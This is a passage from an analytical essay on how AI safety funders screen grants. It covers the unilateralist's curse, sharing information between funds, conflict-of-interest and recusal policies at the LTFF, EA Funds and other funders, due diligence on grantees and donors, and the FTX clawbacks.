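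Another commenter objected that some grants do harm, for instance by funding a combative, unconvincing campaigner or someone who publishes dangerous information without consulting anybody. Chen accepted the point but doubted that it should weigh heavily, and used two imaginary sets of 100 projects to show what that depends on. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth roughly nothing, and Chen thought that funding very freely would do better than trying to pick the top ten or so. In the second, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, and Chen thought that careful filtering would start to matter a lot.

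The numbers support free spending less strongly than Chen suggests. Funding all 100 projects gives +600 in the first set and −1,000 in the second. A fund that screened them about as well as the funds in the earlier calculation, keeping 70% of the great projects and letting through 20% of the harmful ones, would average +620 in the first set and +800 in the second. Screening does slightly better even in the set that Chen chose to favour free spending, before counting the money it saves on duds.

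But Chen also believes that the best projects often look unimpressive at the start. If screening identifies only half of the great ones, it yields +420 in the first set, which is less than funding everything would yield. Chen's example was Manifold, a prediction market that Chen helped to found. Chen says it looked pretty sketchy when it applied to ACX Grants, and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator turned it down, but Scott Alexander funded it anyway. Manifold is a fair example of a good project that was rejected elsewhere, but it doesn't show how many equally sketchy applicants failed.

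Chen still held this view about two years later, and considered adverse selection a smaller problem than a shortage of great projects, a shortage of active donors and slow feedback. That may well be right for the small grants to individuals that Manifund often handles, but it is less convincing for a project that could do damage. Stein-Perlman similarly argues that when there are too few evaluators to investigate everything, a funder should sometimes bet on a project after a quick look, unless the project could do much worse than waste the money.

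### One approval is enough

A rejected applicant can apply to other funds, which gives a bad project more chances to be funded by mistake. Suppose three independent funds, each as accurate as the one in the first calculation, consider the same 100 projects. Together they would fund 29 of the 30 good projects, compared with 21 for a single fund, and 34 of the 70 bad ones, compared with 14. If bad projects achieve nothing, the additional grants are worthwhile as long as a good project produces more than about three and a half times its cost. If each bad project does even half as much harm as a good one does good, the two additional funds make the world worse, even ignoring the money they spend.

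Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied the general form of this situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, and each acts if the action seems to do more good than harm, but their estimates contain random errors. Because one person is enough for the action to go ahead, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the more people there are, the more likely that estimate is to be too high.

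Let *V* be the true value of the action, *N* the number of people, and *F*(*x*) the probability that one person's error is below *x*. The probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single funder would go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four funders and 82% with ten.

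The curse is closely related to adverse selection, but it would arise even if ten equally careful and well-informed funds read the same proposal at the same time. Bostrom and colleagues compare it to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the prize. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less. A funder can likewise suppose that every other funder has looked at a project and declined, and give only if it still seems good. In one version of the model, where true values and errors have the same spread, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever their estimate is above 0. With two people, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

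People can also avoid the curse by pooling what they know, taking a majority vote or letting one person decide. Funders can't easily do any of these without giving up some independence. In April 2023, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy warned Woods that a substantial fraction of the applications rejected in this area seemed harmful in expectation, and that somebody would eventually fund a harmful project if it applied to enough funders. Akash's transcript records several objections. One person had grown sceptical because such warnings tended to concentrate decisions in a small group whose record did not justify it. Another said that people had used the argument to centralise funding around Open Philanthropy, and preferred to tell donors about the risk and trust them to decide. Woods doubted that anyone could be confident enough about a project's harm to stop others from even considering it,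 and pointed out that most of these donors were already giving money away on their own.

The objectors have some support from Bostrom and colleagues, who admit that it is far from clear whether history would have gone better if everyone had deferred to the group. Under such a rule, Daniel Ellsberg probably could not have leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, since most others with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than the ones who failed, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their admission to support its case. Whether AI safety funders defer too much or too little is an empirical question, and neither side of the 2023 argument had data on it.

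### Asking the earlier funders

To guard against this risk, Stein-Perlman recommends checking with grantmakers and experts who might know more, but warns that part of their view may be secret or take too long to explain. It also helps if funders don't reward people for bringing them a project only once it is urgent, since a rushed funder has no time to consult anyone.

By August 2023, the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes fairly regularly for about a year, but data protection made this hard for most applications. Each request also interrupts a busy evaluator, and when a funder asks several people, the applicant has to wait for the slowest. Someone at Manifund commented under Zhang's post that Manifund had checked with the LTFF or another funder on about 2 of its first 20 or so grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them. The commenter thought checking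 was worthwhile for grants above about $50,000. A participant in a later discussion with Chen favored checking mainly when the sum was large, the project was risky or the applicant had been around for a while, because the big funders may never have noticed a small new project.

Funders have less need to ask each other about applicants when they share a pool of applications and assessments. Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and another site, grantmaking.ai, so that all of them could consider an applicant whom one had overlooked. Its evaluators can show their written assessments to everyone on the platform except applicants, and it plans to let evaluators in later rounds read old comments about an organisation. That should prevent most cases in which a donor funds a project without knowing that someone else has found a problem. But it relies on every participant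 to be discreet. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the only restriction on who may take part is that they must be trusted to keep confidential matters confidential.

Funders who pool information can spread mistakes as easily as warnings. One reader of Zhang's post found it odd that funders would share judgements with each other that were too private or too unkind to publish. The reader thought that funders should either say such things openly or drop them, with rare exceptions. In several of the examples, the evidence was the opinion of one scientist or one acquaintance. If funders pass that opinion around, five of them may reject an applicant on the basis of the same phone call, and a sixth who treats those refusals as independent will think the case against the project is overwhelming.

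Zhang agreed with part of this and suggested limits on what funds should share. A fund should not tell other funders merely that a proposal fell below its bar, give its opinion of public research that they can judge for themselves, or reveal anything an applicant said in confidence, such as that a death in the family had stopped the work. It should share its judgement of work that only it has seen and expert advice from a field the other funder doesn't know. It should also share what it has found out about serious misconduct if its informants agree, and if they don't, it can still share its own conclusion. These limits are reasonable and guard against careless sharing, but they don't protect applicants from false accusations they never hear about.

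Shaffer calculates that, in a market with 20 banks, a common credit score that is right only 53% of the time leads to the same rate of bad loans as 20 separate assessments that are each right 90% of the time. But the common score shuts 47% of good borrowers out of every bank, while with separate assessments practically all of them would find a lender somewhere. A bank may be content with that, but a funder who believes, with Chen, that a few great projects matter more than everything else should find it alarming.

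Bostrom and colleagues describe the same danger as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group does too little. With four funders and a project whose true value is +1, the chance that at least one of them wrongly thinks it harmful is about 50%. If a single bad report is enough to end an applicant's chances everywhere, the funders have replaced the unilateralist's curse with this opposite problem. Lightcone Commons has no formal veto, but a damaging comment that everyone reads could work as an informal one.

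People have proposed ways to share warnings without giving each one so much power. One idea in Akash's transcript is a trusted third party who knows about every refusal and puts curious funders in touch with whoever made it, so nobody has to circulate a list. Another is a panel of three randomly chosen evaluators who would withhold a proposal from other funders only if all three thought it harmful. Such a panel would block a project about 6% of the time if 40% of funders think it harmful, and about half the time if 80% do. That protects controversial projects well but stops dangerous ones only moderately well, though the proposal also allows for a second panel when the first one splits.

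Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene studied borrowers whose past rejections were visible to other lenders. Rejected borrowers were less likely to keep looking for a loan, but those who did were, on average, more likely to get one, so lenders were not simply blacklisting them. Perhaps the borrowers who persisted had reason to be confident. A past rejection did reduce the chance of a loan for "opaque" borrowers, about whom lenders knew little else. In AI safety, people seeking their first grant most resemble these opaque borrowers.

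## How are conflicts of interest handled when funders and applicants know one another?

First-time grant applicants are hard for strangers to judge, but in AI safety the evaluator often knows the applicant. A fund manager who once shared an office or a house with an applicant may know far more about their work than the application shows, but may also find it hard to turn them down. This is a conflict of interest, meaning a personal, professional or financial connection that could bias an evaluator's judgement. The usual remedy is recusal, in which the evaluator withdraws from all or part of the decision, but the fund then loses what the evaluator knows about the applicant.

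### Why evaluators know so many applicants

Small funds recruit evaluators from the field they fund, so some applicants are the evaluators' former colleagues, friends or housemates. In *Request for Feedback*, Habryka (2020) expected a significant fraction of the LTFF's grants to go to people or organisations that its managers already had a relationship with. Larger funders have the same difficulty. According to Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, many of its staff are active in the communities that benefit from its grants, or have close ties to them.

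Financial ties are the easiest to write rules about, because they are usually documented. An evaluator might work for the applicant's organisation, own part of it or have lent the applicant money. In early 2020 CEA was drafting a policy for such cases that would apply to all its funds. It defined a manager's "own organization" to include any employer from the past 12 months, any organisation where the manager volunteered or sat on the board, and any that employed a close relative or partner. Under the draft, managers could not propose, argue for or vote for a grant to such an organisation, but they could answer colleagues' questions neutrally. They could also argue against the grant, presumably because doing so was unlikely to be self-interested.

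An evaluator may know an applicant professionally, as a past collaborator, mentor or rival, or personally, as a relative, partner, friend, housemate or enemy. These ties may last for years, and the evaluator may have no money at stake in them. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* separates lasting conflicts, such as a staff member's spouse being an executive at a grantee, from one-off conflicts, such as a grantee paying for a staff member to attend an event. Staff can avoid the one-off conflict by declining the offer, but a spouse's position has to be considered again each time the grant comes up for renewal.

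### The LTFF's draft policy of February 2020

At first, the LTFF handled managers' personal and professional relationships with applicants informally. A manager with a possible conflict, or a colleague who suspected one, left a comment beside the application in the voting spreadsheet. The other managers then decided whether that manager should withdraw from the vote, and in practice they always agreed with the manager's own view. If a conflicted manager's vote had mattered to the result, the published write-up described the relationship, and sometimes a colleague with a weaker connection to the applicant added a second assessment.

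Habryka's draft was an attempt to write this down and add to CEA's rules. It listed the following ties.

| Tie between manager and applicant | Consequence under the draft |
|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual relationship, current or ended less than a year ago | Grounds for recusal |
| Close family relationship | Grounds for recusal |
| Substantial relationship that ended more than a year ago, or a partner in common | Tell the other managers; make it public if the manager votes and the fund makes the grant |
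| Shared home | The same |
| Manager's partner or very close friend depends on the applicant for a job or money | The same |
| Close friendship (about four hours a month together, alone or in a small group, over the past year) | Disclosure, but no recusal |
| Joint project with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work | Disclosure, but no recusal |
| Manager is also considering the applicant for an unrelated job or grant | Disclosure, but no recusal |
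| Ordinary friendship | None |

The draft suggested that a past relationship was "substantial" if it involved more than three dates or lasted more than two weeks. Recusal meant not casting a vote, and the fund would not generally publish recusals.

Habryka added some factors that should make a manager more inclined to disclose a tie but did not require it. One was a large imbalance of power, for instance if the applicant was in serious financial trouble. Others were a history of arguments on social media, a competing project, a debt of gratitude, and an intense shared experience such as a week-long silent retreat or unusually heavy drug use. More generally, managers were to watch for any applicant they would find unusually painful to refuse.

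Several of these factors could bias a manager against an applicant, and the draft gave little protection against this. The LTFF did not publish rejections, so Habryka did not plan to write conflict statements for them. A manager's grudge could therefore cause an application to be rejected without donors or the applicant learning of it. Habryka admitted that this left many decisions without accountability. One commenter suggested giving each rejected applicant a short write-up, including the conflict statement, that the applicant could publish or keep private.

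### How much does a recusal cost?

Commenters on *Request for Feedback* most often objected that the draft was too lax. Some thought that close friends and active collaborators should have to recuse themselves. One commenter could not imagine voting objectively on a housemate or on someone they had been in a relationship with two years earlier, especially if that person was desperate for money.

Habryka argued against frequent recusal on practical grounds. None of the managers worked full-time, together they could spend at most about an hour on each grant, and usually only one or two of them knew enough to assess a given project. Those were also the people most likely to know the applicant. A recused manager could brief the others, but in Habryka's experience recused people stopped arguing for the project, which then often went unfunded. If the briefing persuaded the others, they would mostly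 be voting on how much they trusted their colleague.

Suppose five managers score a request and the bar is an average of 2.5. One is a close friend of the applicant and gives it a 5. The other four know only the written application and give it 3, 2, 2 and 1.

| Friend's role | Scores counted | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes as usual | 5, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2.6 | Passes |
| Withdraws and says nothing | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2.0 | Fails |
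| Withdraws, but tells the others about unpublished results, and two of them raise their scores to 4 | 4, 4, 3, 1 | 3.0 | Passes |

The friend may have given a 5 because they had watched the applicant solve hard problems for a year, or partly out of affection. If affection added one point, a 4 would have lowered the average to 2.4 and the project would have been rejected. The briefing is the best of the three arrangements if the unpublished results are real and the others can check them. If they can't, the friend's opinion still influences the vote through two other people.

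A simple model makes a stronger case for including the friend's score. Suppose the four strangers make independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The friend's errors have a standard deviation of only 1, but the friend also adds *b* points out of affection. Without the friend's score, the average has an expected squared error of (4 × 2²)/4² = 1. With it, the expected squared error is (4 × 2² + 1² + *b*²)/5². Including the friend's score makes the average more accurate unless *b* is above about 2.8 points, which would be very heavy favouritism on a scale from −5 to +5.

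However, favouritism doesn't cancel out over hundreds of applications, as random errors tend to. If a manager overrates every friend by 2 points, each friend's average on a five-person panel rises by 0.4. The LTFF raised its bar by the same amount in August 2023, from 2.5 to 2.9, so the manager's friends would in effect have faced the old bar. By then a single manager evaluated most LTFF applications, so there were few other scores to offset a biased one.

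Habryka preferred to let a manager with a conflict of interest vote, but to collect more references and outside opinions when everyone who strongly supported a grant had a tie to the applicant. His example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. As Habryka understood it, Open Philanthropy's staff had worked on the projects that grew into CSET and were the people best informed about funding it, so he thought it would have been foolish to make them stand aside. Another defender of the draft pointed out that chief executives often promote or dismiss people they are close to, and that many do it well. But a chief executive who keeps an incompetent friend will often see the damage in the company's results, whereas a fund manager may never find out that a friend's grant achieved nothing.

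One commenter compared recusal with the practice of the US Supreme Court, where a judge who withdraws takes no part in the debate or the vote. The commenter argued that a recusal policy achieves nothing if a heavily conflicted manager still makes the decision in practice, and that other people should research the application instead. That would be fairer to applicants without friends at the fund, but it requires evaluators with time to spare, and the LTFF had few of them.

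### Privacy, donors and outside judges

Habryka wanted fund managers to recuse themselves rarely but disclose a lot about their ties to applicants, so that donors could complain if they thought those ties had made a grant worse. This would have put people's past relationships on the internet. Commenters feared that some people would not apply, and that others would feel pressured to agree to publication because they needed the money. Grantees would have seen the write-up before publication and could have asked the fund to change it or to vote again without the manager concerned, but those who needed the money might not have felt free to ask.

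The fund kept recusals private, so managers could avoid publicity about a tie to an applicant by not voting. Managers would then recuse themselves most often over the most embarrassing ties, whether or not those ties caused the most bias.

Another commenter proposed the "pub test", which asks whether the customers of an average pub would find a decision legitimate or fishy. Managers would tell someone else in the organisation about any tie that a reasonable person could think had influenced them. That person would choose a response, such as recusal or a second opinion, and keep a private record in case anyone complained later. The Australian Public Service handles conflicts in much the same way. Habryka also raised the idea of an external board for difficult cases, but worried that such boards spread responsibility so thinly that nobody has a real stake in the outcome. A commenter replied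 that a board could be useful even if its members gave it very little time, as long as its only job was to prevent huge mistakes.

Some readers also objected to the wording. They thought explicit references to drugs and to partners' partners would put off cautious donors, and preferred vaguer terms such as "important social relationships". Habryka replied that romantic relationships were behind more than half of the concrete conflicts of interest they had seen lead to abuses of power, and that the institutions involved had vague policies that did almost nothing about them. This is one person's count of mostly confidential cases, but it is a good reason to name romantic relationships explicitly.

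Nobody had a good answer for how to handle an applicant who knew several fund managers. One commenter wanted at least two people to decide every grant, but didn't want applicants to lose the chance of a grant because they knew too many people at the fund. Habryka expected that requiring managers to recuse themselves over friendships would very often leave only one manager to vote.

### The rule EA Funds adopted

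EA Funds later used an internal policy that nearly reversed the draft's approach. Close friends, housemates and close colleagues of an applicant now had to recuse themselves by default, as partners did. A manager with a conflict told the fund's chair about it, without having to say what kind of relationship it was, and then took no part in the discussion or the vote. The manager also gave up access to the evaluation document without reading it, so that the others could write frankly.

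The managers normally voted in a shared online database. When a conflict was strong, such as when the applicant was a manager's partner or best friend, the others voted in the evaluation document instead, where the conflicted manager could not see the votes. Hiding the votes protects colleagues as much as the applicant, because most people would dislike giving a −3 to a colleague's partner. The others could still ask the recused manager for information or an opinion, as they would ask any outside reference.

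If recusal left nobody able to assess an application, EA Funds would first consider forwarding it to another good grantmaker. If that was difficult, it preferred an evaluation with a conflict of interest to no evaluation or a much worse one. One example in its policy is a technical AI safety researcher who lives with the only fund manager who understands the research. The chair and the executive director would discuss the case carefully, perhaps consult the trustees, and might then make the grant despite the conflict.

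This exception is sensible for a single grant, but it applies most often in the subjects where a fund has the fewest experts. A fund with only one expert in a subject can't do without that person as easily as a fund with three could. It will keep having to rely on that expert's judgement of their friends, with nobody else qualified to notice if it is skewed.

EA Funds did not require managers to disclose conflicts or recusals in public reports. This solved the privacy problem, but donors lost the information Habryka had wanted to give them. In the 2020 discussion, a commenter compared the LTFF to a public company, whose outside investors depend on published information, and Open Philanthropy to a private one, whose few owners can ask for it directly. By this comparison, the LTFF's donors needed public disclosure more than Open Philanthropy's did.

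### Power over applicants, and other funders' rules

Evaluators who recuse themselves from a vote can still have power over the people around them. Wise (2023), in *COI policies for grantmakers*, points out that ordinary workplace policies deal with problems like hiring a brother's company, but were not designed for someone whose whole social circle sees them as able to hand out money. Wise would therefore apply a policy to volunteers and regrantors, and perhaps also to people whom a fund regularly asks for opinions about applicants. These informal advisers can determine whether an applicant gets funded, even though they don't vote.

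Wise recommends that grantmakers not date people they have funded, or ask them out. An exception could apply once some time has passed and one of them has changed roles, so that the grant no longer matters between them. If a serious conflict develops, the fund should tell the grantee that someone else will decide any future application. Otherwise people may start a relationship, or stay in one, because of how it could affect their funding. The LTFF faced a mild version of this problem before it had a written policy, when a manager began dating a potential grantee. The managers had already finished voting, so a rule about votes would not have covered the case.

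Wise suggests that evaluators should disclose ordinary ties, such as being an applicant's friend or housemate, but need not recuse themselves. This is closer to the 2020 draft than to the later EA Funds rule. Evaluators could keep the details to themselves or discuss them privately with someone in a role like human resources. Wise also wants applicants to know the policy, so they can recognise when a fund breaks it.

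Wise quotes an unnamed grant programme that is much more permissive. Its grantmakers may propose grants to friends, colleagues, employees and themselves. The programme screens these proposals more carefully, and the main relationship it rules out is a romantic one.

Coefficient Giving has a legal team that can judge conflicts, which small funds usually lack. Everyone who investigates grants keeps a list of relevant relationships and financial interests and updates it at least once a year. The lawyers then choose a response based on how strong the tie is and whether anybody else could do the review. Responses range from telling the people who approve the grant to full recusal, and can include bringing in an independent reviewer. The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, since a board member owes the nonprofit a duty of loyalty. It bars staff from trading shares on a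 restricted list. Investigators may get a poor performance review for hiding a conflict but aren't penalized for disclosing too much.

Coefficient Giving is no more open with the public than EA Funds was. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it stopped publishing most relationship disclosures in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some had needlessly infringed on the privacy of staff and grantees.

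Recusals do less to hurt an applicant's chances at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. After looking over the applications, its recommenders declare their conflicts, and the group votes on each one. A conflicted recommender may answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stays out of the discussion and cannot direct money to them. Because funding depends on individual recommenders' enthusiasm rather than a majority vote, another recommender who likes the project can still get it funded.

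Strict conflict-of-interest rules can keep good projects from being funded. Astral Codex Ten told rejected applicants to its 2025 grants programme that many of them had great ideas, and listed "complicated conflicts of interest" among the reasons for rejecting some.

### Grants inside the host charity

A manager can step aside when a friend applies, but this doesn't work when the applicant is part of the charity that hosts the fund. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF that supports the effective altruism movement, has given money to CEA for both general costs and particular projects, and has funded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the Forethought Foundation. All three were legally part of Effective Ventures (EV), which also housed the fund, according to EA Funds' *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation*.

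EA Funds said that the fund's managers were independent of EV and that the applications went through the normal procedure. Managers closely associated with a recipient were not allowed to advocate for the grant. This rule covers a manager who used to work at 80,000 Hours, but not the relationship between the fund and EV. EV's trustees were legally responsible for both the fund and the applicant, and the fund relied on EV to check its grants and send its money. Even if every manager with a personal tie withdrew, the rest would still depend on EV while judging its project.

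These grants may have been good. Excluding EV's projects would have barred some of the best-known organisations in the movement because of where they were registered. But an outside reviewer with no connection to EV would have been a better safeguard than personal recusals.

The LTFF made a similar grant in its last months, when it gave seed money to TAIF. Both funds were housed at CEA, and Caleb Parikh planned to advise TAIF. Parikh openly explained that the grant was meant to let TAIF start making grants before it had raised money of its own. Still, a new AI safety fund outside CEA would have had to compete for that money with the LTFF's other applicants.

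### The LTFF's money and Lightcone Commons

When the LTFF closed, its managers sent most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a platform run by Lightcone Infrastructure. Habryka, one of those managers, leads Lightcone Infrastructure and was an evaluator in the platform's first round. Parikh was also an evaluator in that round and manages the ARM Fund, which also funded the round.

Parikh argued that donors had trusted the LTFF's managers with their money, and that a round that included those managers would keep the money under their judgement. The same people would have had influence over the money if the LTFF had spent it directly. Parikh wrote that the managers had discussed what to do with the balance, but did not mention whether Habryka stood aside from the decision to use the platform.

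The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced that Lightcone, Habryka's organisation, had waived its 3% platform fee and the 2% evaluator fee on the LTFF's contribution to avoid any appearance of a conflict. On the planned contribution of about $2 million, the fees would have been about $60,000 for the platform and $40,000 for the evaluators whose recommendations the fund followed. The waiver removed the most obvious ways for Lightcone and the evaluators to profit from the transfer.

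A commenter on the announcement welcomed the waiver but argued that bias in who gets the money was a more important conflict of interest. In such a small field, the commenter said, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. The managers announced no measure comparable to the waiver to address this bias.

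The waiver also did not remove an indirect benefit to Lightcone. Jaan Tallinn's $10 million depended on other funders giving as much. At the launch, their pledges came to about $14.3 million, but without the LTFF and the ARM Fund they would have been about $10.3 million, barely enough. The two funds therefore made Tallinn's contribution much more secure, and the platform fee on it would be $300,000 at the standard rate, although Lightcone charges large funders less. The managers may still have chosen well, since accelerating a promising platform was one of their stated aims. But that aim was also in Habryka's interest, even with the fees on one contribution waived.

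Lightcone Commons mostly relies on disclosure to funders, who can see each evaluator's ranking by default and can stop following anyone who seems to favour friends. Bias is easier to trace in these rankings than in an average of five scores, but one evaluator's bias also has more effect. On a five-person panel, a manager who overrates a friend has only a fifth of the vote, whereas on the platform a friend at the top of one evaluator's list gets the money if any funder follows that list. Funders brought in from outside the field may not know who is friends with whom, and an evaluator may use a pseudonym, though Habryka expects such evaluators to attract less money.

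Some evaluators also raise money for organisations of their own. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on December 1, 2026, included an update on Lightcone Commons and a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, a nonprofit that Mowshowitz has helped with advice and fundraising. Balsa hoped to raise $650,000. Readers of that post can see both roles, but a funder deciding whose list to follow also needs to know which applicants the evaluator has worked with, lived with or dated. Habryka's launch post contained no rule requiring evaluators to disclose this.

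## What does due diligence check, and what changed after FTX collapsed?

Charities check grantees to avoid payments that would be illegal or serve no charitable purpose. They check donors to avoid taking illegally obtained money, or money that someone may later demand back. Small AI safety funds often leave much of this work to a host charity. Effective Ventures (EV), the longtime host of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), had to hand over nearly $27 million after one of its donors, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022.

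### Checking a grantee

Suppose a fund's managers have approved the software engineer's $40,000 stipend. The host charity needs to know that the engineer is a real person and owns the bank account on the form. It must also check that the engineer is not on a government sanctions list, because paying someone on one can be a crime. It needs a description of the work precise enough to show why it is charitable, and a signed agreement that limits the money to that purpose. If the engineer lives abroad, foreign tax rules may apply, and a bank may stop the transfer while it asks questions.

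An applicant who fakes data or bullies colleagues can pass all these checks, so evaluators have to look into conduct separately, through references and informal warnings from other funders.

Fund managers can't waive the legal checks, however much they like the engineer's idea, because the host's board is responsible for the payment. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the English and Welsh regulator's report on EV's UK charity, lists trustees' duties when they make a significant decision. They must stay within their powers, inform themselves sufficiently, manage conflicts of interest and choose something that a reasonable board could have chosen.

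### Why some grants take longer to clear

Unlike a registered charity, an individual has no board or regulator to make sure the money goes to charitable work, so the funder must do more of this itself. Under a 1956 Internal Revenue Service ruling, US charities that support individuals should record each recipient's name and address, the amount, its purpose, how they chose the recipient, and any relationship between the recipient and the charity's officers or large donors. Because AI safety is a small field, funders will often need to think about what to record for that last item.

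Grants to companies raise the problem of private benefit. If a start-up gets $100,000 to build a tool that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, the tool might make everyone safer and also make the founders rich. Charities in both countries may fund an organization that isn't a charity, but they have to tie the money to charitable work and be able to show how the recipient spent it. A lawyer may therefore need to write a contract for this one grant, perhaps requiring the company to publish the tool or its results.

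Policy grants are slow to approve because their legal category depends on what the grantee will do. Research on AI regulation is usually fine, but if the researcher also plans to spend March urging legislators to vote for a bill, someone has to work out how much of the grant is lobbying. A US charity that can receive tax-deductible gifts may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support or oppose election candidates. A 501(c)(4), another type of US nonprofit, may lobby far more freely, but donors normally get no tax deduction for supporting it. A UK charity may campaign for a new law if doing so serves its charitable purpose, but it may not back a political party.

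Caleb Parikh's favourite grants at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) were often of these three kinds. In the fund's closing announcement, Parikh wrote that many of them took up disproportionate time and exposed CEA, which by then hosted the fund, to disproportionate risk. Parikh gradually began to limit what the fund would consider to grants CEA could easily handle, but didn't want to work within CEA's caution, despite thinking it reasonable.

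The effect of this friction is hard to measure. A manager who learns that grants to companies take months of legal work may stop looking for good companies, and rejection rates don't include companies that nobody considered. Parikh didn't say how many grants were affected or how many hours they took, so the account shows that the friction mattered to one experienced grantmaker, but not how much good work it prevented.

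Spending more on legal staff would probably help. EA Funds put its operating costs at about $700,000 for a year in which it moved more than $35 million. That is about two cents per dollar, which looks admirably low, and most of it went on making grants rather than handling donations. But in mid-2022 EV had only one in-house lawyer, who covered every project that operated in the UK, and EV's US charity had no full-time in-house lawyer.

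### The community health team

CEA has a community health team that handles reports of harassment and other harmful behaviour in the effective altruism movement. The *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* says that EA Funds asks the team to help review such problems when they arise in connection with a grant. EA Funds has described this advice as rare and almost always helpful. A typical warning would be that several people had felt uncomfortable around an applicant, so the fund shouldn't pay that person to organise a local group. The fund did not seek the team's opinion on whether a group's strategy was good.

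Some local group organisers had a different impression. One supported warnings about bad behaviour and wanted more of them, but found it hard to know whether to treat the team as a neutral mediator or a boss. That organiser had learned of at least three cases in which a group organiser felt pressured by the team, or a team member intended to recommend against funding any organiser for a particular community.

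Another critic pointed out that people contact the team when something has gone wrong, so most of what it hears about anyone is bad. A socially awkward applicant might make someone uncomfortable at a conference, never find out, and later lose a grant because of it. People who confide in the team may also not expect their reports to reach a funder. By contrast, a grantmaker argued that funding is one of the few ways the movement can enforce basic decency, and that it would be perverse to hold the team responsible for bad actors while forbidding it to warn anyone.

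The team doesn't always use this influence. It once knew of complaints about an organisation applying to the EA Infrastructure Fund but decided not to recommend rejection. Critics found that decision shocking, so the team can expect criticism whether it speaks up or stays silent. A sensible minimum would be to get the consent of whoever made the report and, when it is safe, let the applicant respond. Independence is harder to fix because EA Funds is now part of CEA, so an applicant with a complaint about the fund would be taking it to the fund's parent organisation.

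### Checking a donor

A charity that checks a donor wants to know where the donor's wealth came from, whether a link with the donor would damage the charity's reputation, and whether anyone could demand the money back. Such a demand is especially dangerous for a charity that spends donations within months.

EV had a warning two years before FTX failed. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, with failing to maintain proper safeguards against money laundering. Delo later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $10 million fine. According to a former CEA employee cited in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022), Delo had donated several times to effective altruist causes, and the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement and later an EV trustee, had courted him as a donor.

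By February 2021, EV (then called CEA) had hired an outside firm to research everyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. A second firm traced cryptocurrency donations, and lawyers were helping to write a policy for all donors. These steps also covered EA Funds. When EV announced in 2023 that it had made its donor checks more rigorous, a critic asked how the new policy differed from the old one, and whether the checks had gone from good to excellent or had never been very good in 2021. EV's leadership was later unsure how much effort EV had put into researching donors before November 2022.

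### The Future Fund in 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had promised to give away nearly all of a fortune once estimated at more than $22 billion. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 as one way of doing so. It planned to spend at least $100 million in its first year and had awarded about $160 million by September.

The FTX Future Fund put much of its early effort into regranting. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* describes a first group of 21 part-time grantmakers, most with between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend in about six months. The fund screened their recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compatibility with its tax-exempt status. The grantmakers had to find the projects, talk to the applicants and judge the quality of the work themselves. The fund paid them according to both the quality and the volume of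 their grants, which gave them some reason to recommend projects for funding.

The fund usually approved recommendations within 72 hours. By mid-June, more than 100 regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. About two thirds were below $50,000, a reasonable size for a quick decision, but 11 of the 168 were for at least $500,000 each and made up about three quarters of the money. The fund could still be strict when screening recommendations from people without a budget of their own. It approved 11 of the 21 grants that one of them recommended.

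The Future Fund offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a nonprofit that publishes statistics on global problems, but its trustees rejected the money after due diligence "and other checks", Kahn reports. The nonprofit therefore had nothing to repay. It did not say what its trustees had found, and they may have disliked cryptocurrency or the terms of the grant, so the refusal is not strong evidence that anyone could have spotted the fraud.

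FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The Future Fund's leaders resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its longtermist areas, including AI safety, while it worked out how much to raise its standard for funding.

### The clawbacks

People who had already received their grants could still lose them to a clawback, in which a bankruptcy estate demands the return of money paid out before the bankruptcy so that it can repay creditors, who in this case included FTX's customers. Gifts are a natural target because the company got nothing of comparable value in return. A charity may have to repay a gift even if it accepted the money in good faith and has already spent it.

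The court-appointed FTX Examiner (2024) described how FTX's lawyers tried to recover donations. They worked down a list of more than 1,200 donations, starting with the largest. They contacted more than 300 nonprofits, which had received over $200 million between them, and used court-backed demands for documents on some that were less cooperative. By the spring of 2024 they had collected about $70 million, about a third of the money, from more than 50 nonprofits, about a sixth of those contacted, without going to court over the repayments.

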